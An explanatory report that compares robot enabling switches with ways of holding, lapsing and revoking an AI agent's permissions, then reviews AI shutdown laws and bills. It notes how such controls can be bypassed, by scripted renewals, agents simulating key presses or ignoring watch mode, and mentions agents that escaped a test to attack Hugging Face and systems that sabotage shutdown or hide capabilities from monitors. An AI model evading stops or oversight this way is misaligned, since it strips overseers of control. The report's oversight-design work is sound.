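Collins had twelve men aged 21 to 30 rest three fingers on a touch pad and watch a robot from behind a plywood barrier. When the robot moved wrongly, they were to release the pad and hit an emergency stop button on a simulated pendant. Moving the hand from pad to button took between 0.11 and 0.17 seconds on average, depending on the button's size and position. An enabling switch saves that time because releasing it stops the robot. This shortens the robot's travel by about 3 to 4 cm at 250 mm/s and by 22 to 34 cm at 2 m/s.

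These are best-case figures, because the men had practised 20 stops, knew that the robot would go wrong and were in no danger. They had also been told to let go, so the experiment can't show what people do by instinct.

#### Whether the evidence is good enough

All of this is weak evidence about how often people clench, but the decision to add a third position doesn't depend on the rate. With a two-position switch, a person who clenches in fright keeps the robot moving towards them. The third position removes that failure, though it makes the switch more complicated and occasionally causes an unwanted stop. Showing that people sometimes clench is nearly enough to justify the third position, and the Japanese experiment shows that they do.

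The weak evidence matters more for people who neither let go nor clench. Some people in the experiment kept pressing as before, and a three-position switch doesn't protect them. Epson warns that its switch protects only an operator who notices the danger. A programmer looking down at the gripper while the robot's elbow swings round from behind would also keep pressing. Manual mode therefore needs its speed limit even if the switch works perfectly.

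### Controls that resemble an enabling device

Several other controls also involve holding or pressing something to keep people safe:

| Control | Does it start motion? | If the hand lets go | If the hand clenches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-position enabling device | No | Machine stops | Machine stops |
| Two-position dead-man switch | Usually not | Machine stops | Machine keeps moving |
| Hold-to-run control | Yes | Machine stops | Machine keeps moving |
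| Two-hand control | Yes | Machine stops | Machine keeps moving |
| Emergency stop | No | No effect | No effect |

A hold-to-run control is a button that drives the machine while someone presses it. The movement keys on a robot pendant usually work this way, so a programmer typically uses them and an enabling device at the same time.

A two-hand control, common on presses, keeps both hands away from the tool by requiring one on each of two buttons. It protects only the person pressing, and it doesn't suit teaching because the programmer needs a free hand. People can also defeat the control by fixing one button down, so it can require both presses at nearly the same moment. Fukaya and colleagues had 29 people aged 55 or over and nine in their early twenties press two buttons 100 times each. The average gap was 17 milliseconds for the older group and 12 for the younger, and the longest was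 180. They proposed accepting only presses within 100 milliseconds of each other, compared with the 200 to 1,000 milliseconds that existing rules allowed.

The two-position dead-man switch is the older form of the enabling device. The 1999 American standard required the three-position type, but only for new robots. IEC 60947-5-8 covers only three-position switches.

An enabling switch stops the robot if the programmer faints and drops the pendant, whereas an emergency stop works only if someone presses it. But an emergency stop latches and an enabling switch doesn't, so a programmer who lets go and squeezes again is immediately allowed to move the robot. Letting go is therefore a poor way to make the cell safe for a colleague who wants to reach into the gripper, and the pendant also needs its own emergency stop.

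### Several people in one cell

An enabling switch responds only to the person holding it. If a mechanic is crouching behind the arm, a programmer standing in front may not realize that it is backing towards the mechanic. Under the 1999 American standard, as Miyauchi and colleagues quote it, normally only the person teaching the robot may be in its restricted space, and that person must have sole control of its motion. Anyone else who has to be there must carry and use their own enabling device.

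The extra devices are usually grip switches, handles that contain little besides an enabling switch. Only the programmer can start the robot, and it may move only while everyone holds their switch in the middle position, so any one person can stop it. Miyauchi and colleagues prefer a handle squeezed with the whole hand to one with a thumb button, because it tires the fingers less and responds directly when a startled person clenches.

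Each extra switch also causes more false stops. If each person accidentally loosens or over-tightens their grip twice an hour, a team of three stops the robot six times an hour. Each person also loses the use of one hand, which the mechanic may need for the repair. Epson advises having one person operate the robot wherever possible. If more are necessary, it advises them to keep in contact and take precautions such as appointing a supervisor.

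The circuit can check that three switches are in the middle position, but it can't detect a fourth person who enters without one. That person can't stop the robot by reflex, so someone has to enforce a rule at the gate that everyone who enters carries a switch.

### What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 changed

Hartmann and colleagues list several changes that affect manual work. One is that the new Part 1 explicitly covers hazards from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A robot maker who knows that programmers sometimes tie down the enabling switch can therefore no longer treat this as purely the customer's fault.

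The definitions now include the teach pendant, and new notes cover hand-guided control, in which a person steers the arm by holding it. The edition also refers to IEC 62745, on cableless controls. With a wireless pendant, the robot has to treat a lost signal like a released switch. The new cybersecurity requirements concern unauthorised access to networked robots. Someone with that access could undermine manual mode by changing the mode or starting a program while a person is inside the safeguarded space.

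Since the requirements now depend on the robot's class, a designer shouldn't assume that performance level d with category 3 applies to every arm.

The switch standard may also change soon. IEC lists its stability date as 2026, when the committee will decide whether to confirm, amend, replace or withdraw it.

### Defeating the switch

Someone who has to hold a switch all day may strap or tape the grip to keep the switch in the middle position. On B-COMMAND's smallest model, the tape has to press with more than about 2 or 3 newtons and less than 15. That is harder than taping down a two-position switch, where any tight strap works, but a patient person can do it.

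If someone tapes the switch in its middle position, letting go no longer stops the robot. Squeezing hard still does, but people often tape a switch so that they can put the pendant down. The robot then moves without anyone's continuing consent, while the controller receives the same signals it would receive from an attentive programmer. Two contacts and a safety relay don't detect the tape, because both contacts are working and give matching signals.

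Supervisors and workers at sites such as ports and automated warehouses told Fukaya and colleagues that people sometimes have to switch off interlocks to do irregular jobs. They also avoid stopping machines because restarting is complicated, or because a stop could mean overtime or a missed shipment. A switch that stops the robot at every slight change of grip gives people another reason to bypass it.

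One remedy is to check that the switch signal changes, since tape holds it constant. The controller could block manual mode until it detects the switch open, which would catch tape that was already in place. It could also require a release after, say, ten minutes of continuous holding. Fukaya and colleagues built a start button on this principle. It sends its signal only when somebody holds it for a set time and then lets go, so a button held down by tape or a weld does not start the machine.

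Asking a programmer to let go of the switch every ten minutes can interrupt a delicate approach, and a determined programmer will re-tape the switch after each request. A longer interval annoys people less but leaves a taped switch undetected for longer. It may be more effective to make the switch easier to hold, with a middle position that takes little force and a pendant that lets the programmer change hands, and to do as much of the teaching as possible outside the fence.

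## Could permission for a software agent be held like an enabling switch?

A robot's enabling switch permits motion only while somebody holds it in its middle position. A software agent's access usually lasts from when a person grants it until somebody withdraws it. Three designs come closer to a held switch. A harness can ask a person to approve each action, a product can let the agent work only while a person watches, or the agent can depend on credentials that expire within seconds or minutes unless somebody renews them.

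Writers tend to compare these designs with a dead man's switch or a driver's hands on the steering wheel. The three-position device has more features than either, and some suit an agent much better than others.

### Permission that lapses by itself

*Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, a forum post, recommends controls that trigger by default, as an enabling switch does when its holder faints, because they work even if nobody has detected a threat. Agents particularly need such controls because, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an agent that loses authority partway through a task and has no way to escalate will carry on where a person would stop.

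Some products called "kill switches" have no such default. Okta, which sells identity management software, says its kill switch for agents is a manual action that policy violations and odd behaviour will not trigger. Administrators have to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorisation server to stop the agent from obtaining new tokens.

#### Approval of each action

If a harness asks before an action and the person doesn't answer, the agent waits, just as a robot stops when the programmer lets go of the enabling switch. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) found that four of five harnesses waited for an answer without any time limit. One of the design rules Joshi drew up after building one harness and testing others is that the harness must never answer for the person. A timeout that counted silence as consent would do the opposite of an enabling switch,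 because it would let the agent act when the person did nothing.

Approvals also prevent mistakes. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that Operator, an early agent that used a web browser, made 13 errors in 100 test tasks without safeguards. Five of the errors were severe or hard to undo. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk by about 90%.

Waiting for approval protects only against actions that the harness or model asks about. Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. An "always allow" setting stays on after the person leaves, much like tape around the grip of an enabling switch. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that an approval pause in five agent frameworks didn't hold back other actions launched in the same step. People who approve hundreds of harmless requests may also stop reading them.

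#### A supervised mode

Operator had a "watch mode" for sites where mistakes have serious consequences, such as email. It paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the work on returning. Of these products, Operator came closest to an enabling switch, because in watch mode the agent's permission depended on the user being present.

How fast such a mode reacts depends on how it detects that the user is away. According to Zapvol's *Session Model*, the documentation of a small vendor's browser extension, the extension revokes the agent's access as soon as the user locks the screen. It also revokes access when the whole machine has received no input for 30 minutes, by default. It waits that long because someone who isn't typing may still be reading.

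#### Credentials that need renewing

Security advice increasingly favours short-lived credentials. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, a security executive says time-bound credentials keep agents from operating "in perpetuity". Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* says an agent should have the access a task needs while it does that task, and ideally "not one second longer". The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security When Authorization Outlives Intent* recommends tokens that renew "only when context allows".

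A credential can behave like an enabling switch only if its renewal depends on a signal from a person. That condition matters more than how long the credential lasts. If the harness renews a 60-second credential automatically, a thief who copies it has at most a minute to use it, but the agent can run forever after its operator has left.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, has worked out the mechanism in detail for agents that start other agents:

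1. The parent agent signs a short message, the heartbeat, every 10 seconds.
2. Each sub-agent includes a recent heartbeat whenever it proves its identity to a service.
3. The service checks the signature and compares the heartbeat's age with its own clock, without contacting a central server.
4. If the parent stops, its last heartbeat soon becomes too old, and services refuse all its descendants.

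A sub-agent can keep working for at most the maximum age a service accepts, plus one heartbeat interval and any clock error. Deochake calculates this limit as 40 seconds with a 10-second interval, compared with 60 minutes for a typical token under OAuth, the common standard for delegated access. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, access ended throughout the hierarchy within the predicted time.

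However, the heartbeat comes from a parent agent, which goes on sending it even if the operator faints. Deochake says that the protocol doesn't detect misbehaviour and that somebody else has to shut the parent down. The protocol would become an enabling device if the topmost heartbeat came from a switch in a person's hand.

AgentWallet, a tool listed on HN Showcase, has a "dead man's switch" that terminates an agent when the agent itself misses a heartbeat. This catches a crashed agent, but a runaway agent that still sends its heartbeats on time would pass the check.

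The idea of stopping AI by withholding something it needs is older than these products. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposed that AI systems should need short-lived tokens to run, so that the issuer could shut the systems down by issuing no more tokens.

### Counting the actions that get through

In an illustrative case, an agent makes 5 tool calls a second. Something goes wrong, and its supervisor needs 2 seconds to react and let go of whatever signals permission. The agent's credential is valid for 60 seconds, and nothing renews it once the supervisor lets go.

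The agent makes 5 × 2 = 10 calls while the person reacts. If a gateway checks the person's signal before every call, the agent makes no more after that. If the agent stops only when its credential expires, and the person let go just after a renewal, it makes up to 5 × 60 = 300 more. The average is 150, since the person is equally likely to let go at any point in the credential's life.

| Design | Most calls at 5 a second | Most calls at 1 a second |
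|---|---|---|
| Approval of each call | 0 without approval | 0 without approval |
| Held signal, checked at every call | 10 | 2 |
| Heartbeat, 40 seconds at worst | 210 | 42 |
| 60-second credential | 310 | 62 |
| 60-minute token | 18,010 | 3,602 |

Approving each call looks best in the table, but if the person takes 2 seconds to read and answer each request, the agent slows from 5 calls a second to one every 2 seconds. An hour's work then takes ten hours.

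The result changes if the person stops responding without choosing to let go, for example by falling asleep at the desk. A switch that needs muscle tension opens when their grip relaxes. A mode that depends on detecting activity keeps the agent running until its timer runs out, which allows up to 9,000 calls with a 30-minute timer. A shorter timer interrupts people who are only reading.

These figures also assume that the service checks every call, which a database with an open session may not do.

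### Reduced speed

The maximum number of calls is the rate multiplied by the sum of the reaction time and the credential's remaining life. A cap of one call a second therefore cuts every figure in the table to a fifth. Shortening the credential to 10 seconds without a cap allows 60 calls, compared with 62 for a capped 60-second credential. But only the cap reduces the number of calls the agent makes while the person is still reacting, from 10 to 2. With both measures, the total is 12.

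A cap on all calls would make the job take five times as long. But much of an agent's work is reading, which usually changes nothing. If one call in five changes something, a cap of one change a second hardly slows the job, and it prevents bursts of five changes a second. The cap has to apply to the whole account. Otherwise an agent could start 50 sub-agents, each within its own limit, and together they could make 3,100 changes in 62 seconds.

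Robot makers routinely provide a reduced-speed manual mode, but agent products offer little like it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents, found almost no controls between full operation and complete shutdown. For example, when the design tool Figma had a problem with its Make Design feature, the company disabled the whole feature. Users who regained control often did so from outside the product, through an administrator or a second device.

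Slowing a robot in manual mode makes it easier to stop and also reduces the harm it can do, because an arm moving at 250 mm/s has 1/64 of the kinetic energy it has at 2 m/s. Slowing an agent doesn't reduce the harm each action can do, since an agent limited to one call a second can still delete a whole database in a single call. Agents therefore need a limit on the size of each action, such as 40 euros per refund or 500 rows per change, as well as a limit on speed.

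### Permission without a command

*Safe use of the FlexPendant*, from a robot manual, states that the enabling device "allows potentially hazardous functions but does not initiate them". Permission for a software agent can work the same way if it opens a period in which the agent may act, and the agent's own request triggers each action.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that works this way. A person can switch on "Agent execution", which lets the agent register sample plates and submit a single injection to an instrument but does not itself start anything. While it is off, the agent can still fill in the injection form, but a person has to submit it. Revoking the permission takes effect before the agent's next action that changes anything, although an injection already under the instrument's control runs to completion.

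Unlike an enabling switch, this toggle stays on when the person leaves the room. It separates permission from command but doesn't make permission lapse. Heartbeats make permission lapse without separating it from command, which suggests that a product could combine a toggle with a heartbeat.

When a person approves a software agent's actions one at a time, the same click both permits an action and starts it. Somebody who approves a refund without thinking therefore sends it, as if squeezing an enabling switch also started the robot arm.

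*ADR-021*, a software project's design note, comes closest to a hand on a switch. A person must hold down Enter for 3 seconds before a command that wipes the project's database can run. Releasing the key early cancels the command, and after 10 seconds without a key press the program advises any AI agent to ask its human. In the project's own tests, people took 5.2 seconds on average and 98% succeeded. The note calls the device a "Live Man Switch", but it works more like a start button guarded against accidental presses, because the hold ends before the deletion begins and letting go during the deletion does not stop it.

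The note acknowledges that an agent could simulate the key press or bypass the program, and estimates that this would take minutes to hours. That estimate looks too long now that agents routinely operate keyboards and write their own scripts. A held signal therefore has to come from something the agent can't operate, such as a pedal or a phone connected to another computer.

When permission returns, a robot arm should wait for a fresh press of a movement key. Similarly, the gateway should refuse calls made during a lapse instead of queuing them. Otherwise, an employee who returns and restores permission would also release a backlog that nobody has looked at.

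### A person present at the hazard

A programmer inside the fence can see and hear the robot arm, and has good reason to watch it because it could hit them. An agent's supervisor is in no such danger, and sees a wrong refund only as one more line on a screen.

OpenAI carried the supervised mode over from Operator to its Atlas browser. *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* says that the agent pauses on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user is watching. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) reports trying it on GitHub and an online bank, where the agent kept navigating after he switched to another application. This was one person's trial soon after the launch, and OpenAI may have changed the feature since.

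Even when watch mode works, it checks only that the page is open. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 agent systems and suggest that regulators could require a watch mode for sensitive tasks. They warn that the mode doesn't guarantee attention, and compare the user to a Tesla driver who keeps both hands on the wheel but looks elsewhere. Triggering the mode too often would interrupt the work with needless handovers.

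*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) supports the warning with an experiment in which people supervised agents on web pages with manipulative designs. In watch mode they became reactive, often overlooked the manipulation and failed to step in at the right moments. Some narrowed their attention to what the agent was doing and missed the alternatives on the page.

Requiring the user's attention is also the most burdensome part, and products are moving away from it. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* lists watch mode among the safeguards, but it now opens with a notice that the agent is no longer available. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that in the replacement, the agent keeps working after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone. It pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, and sign-ins persist for later tasks until they expire.

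*Calm Agent* (2026) assumes that people check on agents only now and then, so its design principle is that a decision that can wait should stay open until the user returns. People delegate work largely so that they can do something else, and having to hold a switch all day would remove most of the benefit.

### Letting go and clenching

The third position exists because frightened people sometimes tighten their grip, a reaction that Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design* calls the "death grip".

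Supervising a software agent from a screen doesn't trigger the reflexive clench that a third position detects. The supervisor isn't in danger, and a mistake such as a wrong refund won't make their hand tighten. Someone hurrying through a pile of requests may click "approve" repeatedly, which looks a little like clenching, but the cause is habit or impatience, and a third position wouldn't detect either.

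A designer could still argue that the agent should stop when the user presses harder as well as when they let go. If a held key carries the permission, an alarmed person might press it harder, and the agent would keep going. The software could treat any other key press or click during the hold as a stop. This would take little work, but it would cause false stops, and there is no evidence that people at screens press harder when alarmed. The Japanese experiment with the lunging robot justified the third position on industrial robots, and nobody seems to have run an equivalent for agents.

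The reflex also made the programmer's reaction fast. A supervisor has to read something, understand it and conclude that it is wrong, so the 2 seconds in the example are optimistic. In the migration job, the employee noticed the wrong refunds after 62 seconds. At 5 calls a second, that is 310 calls before anyone reacts, as many as the 60-second credential allows in the worst case above. Permission that lapses helps when the supervisor has left, but it helps much less when the supervisor is present and hasn't noticed the problem.

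### One switch for each person exposed

Everyone who enters a robot cell during teaching should carry an enabling switch, but the equipment limits how many can be connected. According to Universal Robots' *Three Position Enabling Device*, the company's control box accepts the pendant's switch and one external device, so a third person needs some other arrangement.

The people exposed to the migration agent are the company's 10,000 customers, who don't know it exists. Giving each of them a switch would be useless anyway, because if each customer let go only once a year, the agent would stop more than once an hour on average.

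The company can give the switches to the people responsible for each system. The database administrator would renew the agent's access to the balances, and somebody in finance would renew the payment key. If the finance employee goes to lunch, refunds stop but the conversion continues. This is an advantage over the robot cell, where one loosened grip stops the whole arm. The drawback is that the people holding the switches are no longer the ones who would be hurt, since the customers bear the losses.

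### When to require a held permission

The argument for holding permission this way is that people often go home, lose their connection or forget a job they started, and the permission then lapses without anyone having to send a stop message. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent's authority can become inappropriate even when the agent hasn't changed, for instance because a security control elsewhere has failed. Authority should therefore be reversible and last only while current evidence justifies it.

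However, a lapse in permission stops the work abruptly, at a moment nobody chose. It could leave some balances in cents and others in euros, so the script has to survive a category 0 stop at any point. False lapses are also a nuisance. Deochake reports that grace periods and spare heartbeats cut wrongful refusals to 0.01% under extreme packet loss, but these measures don't help when the operator gets up to make coffee. An operator who finds the renewals tiresome can write a three-line script to send them, which defeats the safeguard, like taping down a physical enabling switch.

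During normal production, a fence protects people from an industrial robot, and an enabling switch is needed only when somebody has to work inside the fence. By the same reasoning, an agent that can reach only a copy of the data can run all night without anyone holding a switch. Joshi proposes a similar rule for agent harnesses, under which the harness must immediately refuse any action that would normally need approval if no person started the turn.

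The migrating company could let the agent copy records unattended, since it can repeat a failed copy, but require an employee to hold a pedal while it sends refunds. If the agent sends one 40-euro refund a second, 600 refunds take ten minutes, which is a reasonable time to ask an employee to watch. If the payment credential lasts 10 seconds and renews only while the employee holds the pedal, the agent can send at most 10 more refunds, or 400 euros, after the employee releases it.

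## What AI laws and guidelines require of a stop

ISO 13850 specifies who may start an emergency stop, by what action, how much of the machinery it covers, what state the machine must end in, and what must happen before a restart. Lawmakers have begun to address the same five questions for AI, mostly in bills and recommendations that are not yet binding. The table compares ISO 13850 with the EU's AI Act and the two most developed American proposals.

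| | ISO 13850 | EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | California recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop | Anyone at the machine | People assigned to oversee the system | Homeland Security orders, the company acts | State officials order, the company acts |
| By what action | One press or pull | A "stop" button or similar procedure | An order, after consulting two other officials | An order, on compelling evidence |
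| How far | The whole machine, or a section declared beforehand | The system | From one account to the whole model | The least restrictive measure that ends the threat |
| Resulting state | No hazardous movement, no new hazards | "Safe state", undefined | Company keeps the model's weights and records | The threat has gone |
| Restart | Manual reset, then a separate start | No rule | No rule | State withdraws the order once the imminent danger passes |

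### The EU's stop button and other brief provisions

Article 14 covers what the AI Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. As Perez quotes it, people must be able to interrupt such a system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. An amendment of July 2026 postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

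The Article lets the people an organisation has assigned to oversee the system stop it. ISO lets a wider group press the stop button, including a visitor who sees a sleeve caught in a conveyor.

The Act doesn't define a safe state, which is harder to identify for software than for a conveyor. If somebody stops a hiring tool after it has ranked 600 of 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter starts inviting people from the unfinished list, the other 400 lose their chance. A safe state would probably mean withholding the ranking until a person or a repaired tool had assessed everyone. ISO 13850 doesn't list a safe state for every machine either, but type C standards define much of this for particular machines, and AI has hardly any equivalent so far.

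The migration agent would probably escape Article 14 altogether, because moving customer records and paying refunds isn't among the listed high-risk uses.

Other instruments mention stopping more briefly. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, according to Perez. In the United States, the voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends having mechanisms to disengage or deactivate an AI system that doesn't perform as intended, and people responsible for those mechanisms. Neither phrase specifies how far a stop should reach or who may end it.

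### The Fraunhofer catalogue

Of the AI laws and guidelines, the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, borrows most closely from machinery. It is an assessment catalogue for developers and auditors that sorts the risks of an AI application into six dimensions, including "autonomy and control" and "safety and security". For each risk area, the developer analyses the risk, sets criteria, documents the measures taken and reaches an overall assessment.

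Its stop criteria follow ISO 10218-1, the robot standard, almost directly:

- The stop takes priority over all other functions.
- It stays active until somebody resets it.
- A reset requires an explicit confirmation.

All three describe how a stop behaves once it has begun, and they suit software well. A harness can enforce them with a stop record that the agent can't edit.

But the robot standard has requirements that are not in the three criteria. In the 2011 edition, which was current when the catalogue appeared, the stop has to end every hazard that the robot controls and remove drive power from its actuators. Resetting the stop may permit a restart but must not cause one.

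The most important omission is drive power. Suppose a harness suspends the migration agent's loop, ignores everything else the agent tries to do, and waits for someone to click "resume" and confirm. That would meet all three criteria even if a script the agent had launched kept sending refunds. An auditor would also need a criterion that the stop removes the authority of the agent and anything it has started.

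The German original dates from July 2021, before companies commonly gave language models tools and credentials, so its approach to stopping fits a single application better than an agent that starts other programs.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which two members introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917, is much more detailed. It would apply to AI systems whose training computation would cost more than 100 million dollars at cloud prices, and to companies that earn at least 500 million dollars a year from such a system and offer it to others. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would order a stop and the company would carry it out on its own servers, rather than through a single switch.

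Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

1. stop inference, meaning that the model produces no further output
2. cut off users' access
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
4. shut the system down

The bill also requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider mandating, but not to mandate, slowing a model, disabling single capabilities and moving dependent services to an older version, although Anadolu Agency lists these among the bill's demands. They are the bill's nearest equivalent to a category 1 stop, because a hospital or bank that relies on the model could switch to something else before the model shuts down.

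The third ability would have helped in June 2026, when the narrowest stop Anthropic had was to withdraw two models from everyone. But a company can suspend the right accounts only if it can tell which ones the order concerns, and the bill doesn't require it to know its users' nationality.

#### What triggers an order

The Secretary, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. If the Secretary found that a "covered incident" had occurred, an order could follow, and its severity would have to match the incident. Four kinds of event count:

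- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct that the developer didn't intend causes at least 10 deaths or 100 million dollars of damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Only the second requires harm on a large scale. The others could allow an order before anyone is hurt, as with an emergency stop. Read literally, the fourth covers even a coding assistant that edits the wrong file, so in practice the Secretary would decide which cases mattered.

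The bill doesn't count events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This is a serious gap, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exemption covered the whole run. A clause ending the exemption as soon as a system acts outside the test environment would settle this.

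#### After the order

The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify the people affected where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary would then verify this through an audit or inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the order would stay in force while the request was pending. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and the request would count as refused if no answer came. A federal appeals court could also review the order.

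Ignoring an order could cost a company up to 20 million dollars a day. At the maximum, 25 days of penalties would equal a year's revenue from the system for a company that only just qualified.

The bill has no rule on restarting. An order has no expiry date, and nobody has to inspect anything before the model returns to service, whereas ISO 13850 expects an inspection before a reset. The audit checks whether the company obeyed, but not whether it found the fault. Anthropic returned its models to service in June and July gradually and on the basis of evidence. Perez calls this a "structured reopening" and says current stop provisions almost entirely neglect such reopenings. The bill could require something similar, such as a written account of the cause and a test of the repair.

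The bill's required actions also don't extend far enough beyond the model. If the model supplier stopped inference, the migration agent's script would keep running, and the supplier can't revoke the migrating company's database password. That company is far too small for the bill to cover, so it would have no duty to build its own stop.

The bill also does not provide for regular tests. The audit comes after an order, so a company's shutdown procedure might fail the first time anyone needed it, like an emergency stop button that nobody has pressed for years. The Secretary could use general investigative powers to demand a drill.

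### The other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced AI models sold in the United States. The companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried on 16 September to pass the bill by a fast procedure that requires every senator's consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected, which blocked the attempt. The bill could still go through the ordinary process.

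Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds largely avoid this problem, since few prescription tools earn $500 million a year. Paul also wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a delay.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two other House proposals related to stopping AI. The Frontier Act, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would apply to the development of new models, whereas the Kill Switch Act covers models in use. The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced in September, would have NIST develop ways of finding and controlling agents. WLRN expected little progress soon because the House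 was about to recess until after the November elections.

### California's change of position

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that revived the idea. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) points out that the order doesn't require a kill switch. It gave state agencies and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, and Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that they had to judge whether a mandatory switch was technically feasible and would work.

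One idea in the order is for an independent organisation to check on an ongoing basis that the switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). This has a direct parallel in machinery, and would catch the silent failures that the federal bill could miss. But it depends on auditors who are willing to report a failure. A staff member at METR, which evaluates models for AI companies, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep the laboratories happy, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The experts therefore suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself.

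Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Anadolu Agency, describes the proposed power:

- State officials could order a company to halt a model, given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control.
- The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it.
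- Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.
- They would withdraw the order when the imminent danger had passed.
- The state's emergency services office would investigate every order and update its safety guidance.

This is the only one of the American proposals with a rule for ending a stop. Withdrawing an order resembles resetting a machine, because it permits a restart but leaves that decision to the company. But the danger may seem to have passed only because the model is off, and if the state withdrew the order for that reason, the same fault could return. Finishing the investigation before withdrawing the order would close this gap, though it could keep a useful model offline for months.

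The experts also want developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of the 15 days the federal bill allows.

It is less clear what happens when a company wants to stop a model but can't. CalMatters describes the power as applying to companies that refuse to act, while Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, also includes developers that "cannot" contain a system. An order to a developer that has lost control achieves little by itself. Perez proposes emergency authority over the infrastructure layer, which would let officials give orders to others, such as the firms whose computers run the system.

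None of this is law, and the recommendations need the legislature's approval. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) presents them as a response to federal inaction. Saxena reported on 26 November that Newsom's administration had drafted the legislation and that Newsom wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Lawmakers were due back on 7 December, which would leave them little more than two weeks.

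### How often somebody stops a harmful system

Perez tried to measure the problem that these rules address, starting with some 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm and keeping 1,213. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each of these under a protocol Perez had fixed beforehand. They found no stop in about 970 incidents, or roughly 80%.

Where somebody could have stopped the system and didn't, the models also labeled what was missing. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly legal authority or an institution to use it, while for physical harms and agents it was mostly the technical means. The examples above fit this pattern. A company can take a misleading chatbot offline in minutes if somebody has the power to require it, whereas the employee watching wrong refunds go out has every reason to act but no single control that works.

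The greatest weakness is that language models did the coding. Two models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people. A news report may also omit that the company later switched a feature off, and a model could take the omission to mean that no stop occurred.

The main finding would survive many such errors. If a tenth of the 970 cases had actually ended in a stop, the share without one would fall from 80% to 72%. Stops would be the usual outcome only if more than a third of the 970 were misclassified. The findings about what was missing are less reliable, because the models had to judge what might have happened instead of reading what did.

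The 80% also doesn't describe AI systems in general, because a collection of harmful incidents leaves out every case where someone pressed stop in time to prevent harm. Accident records undercount successful emergency stops for the same reason.

The study's second survey covers 40 governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding stop requirements, and none of the 40 fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The share with binding requirements depends on which instruments Perez chose, and one binding law for a large market can matter more than dozens of voluntary guidelines. The gap on resuming operation is a more reliable finding because it holds for all 40 instruments and for the text of the Kill Switch Act.

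### Writing detailed rules now or waiting

Supporters of detailed rules include Rep. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the House bill, whose office argues on its website that no law ensures that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down. The June withdrawal also showed the disadvantage of having no narrow stop ready when an order arrives. Lieu's office also argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets.

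Lawmakers have regulated stopping before the technology was perfect. Perez points out that Congress required continuous brakes on interstate trains in 1893 so that the driver could control the speed. Brakes have improved a great deal since then but still serve that purpose.

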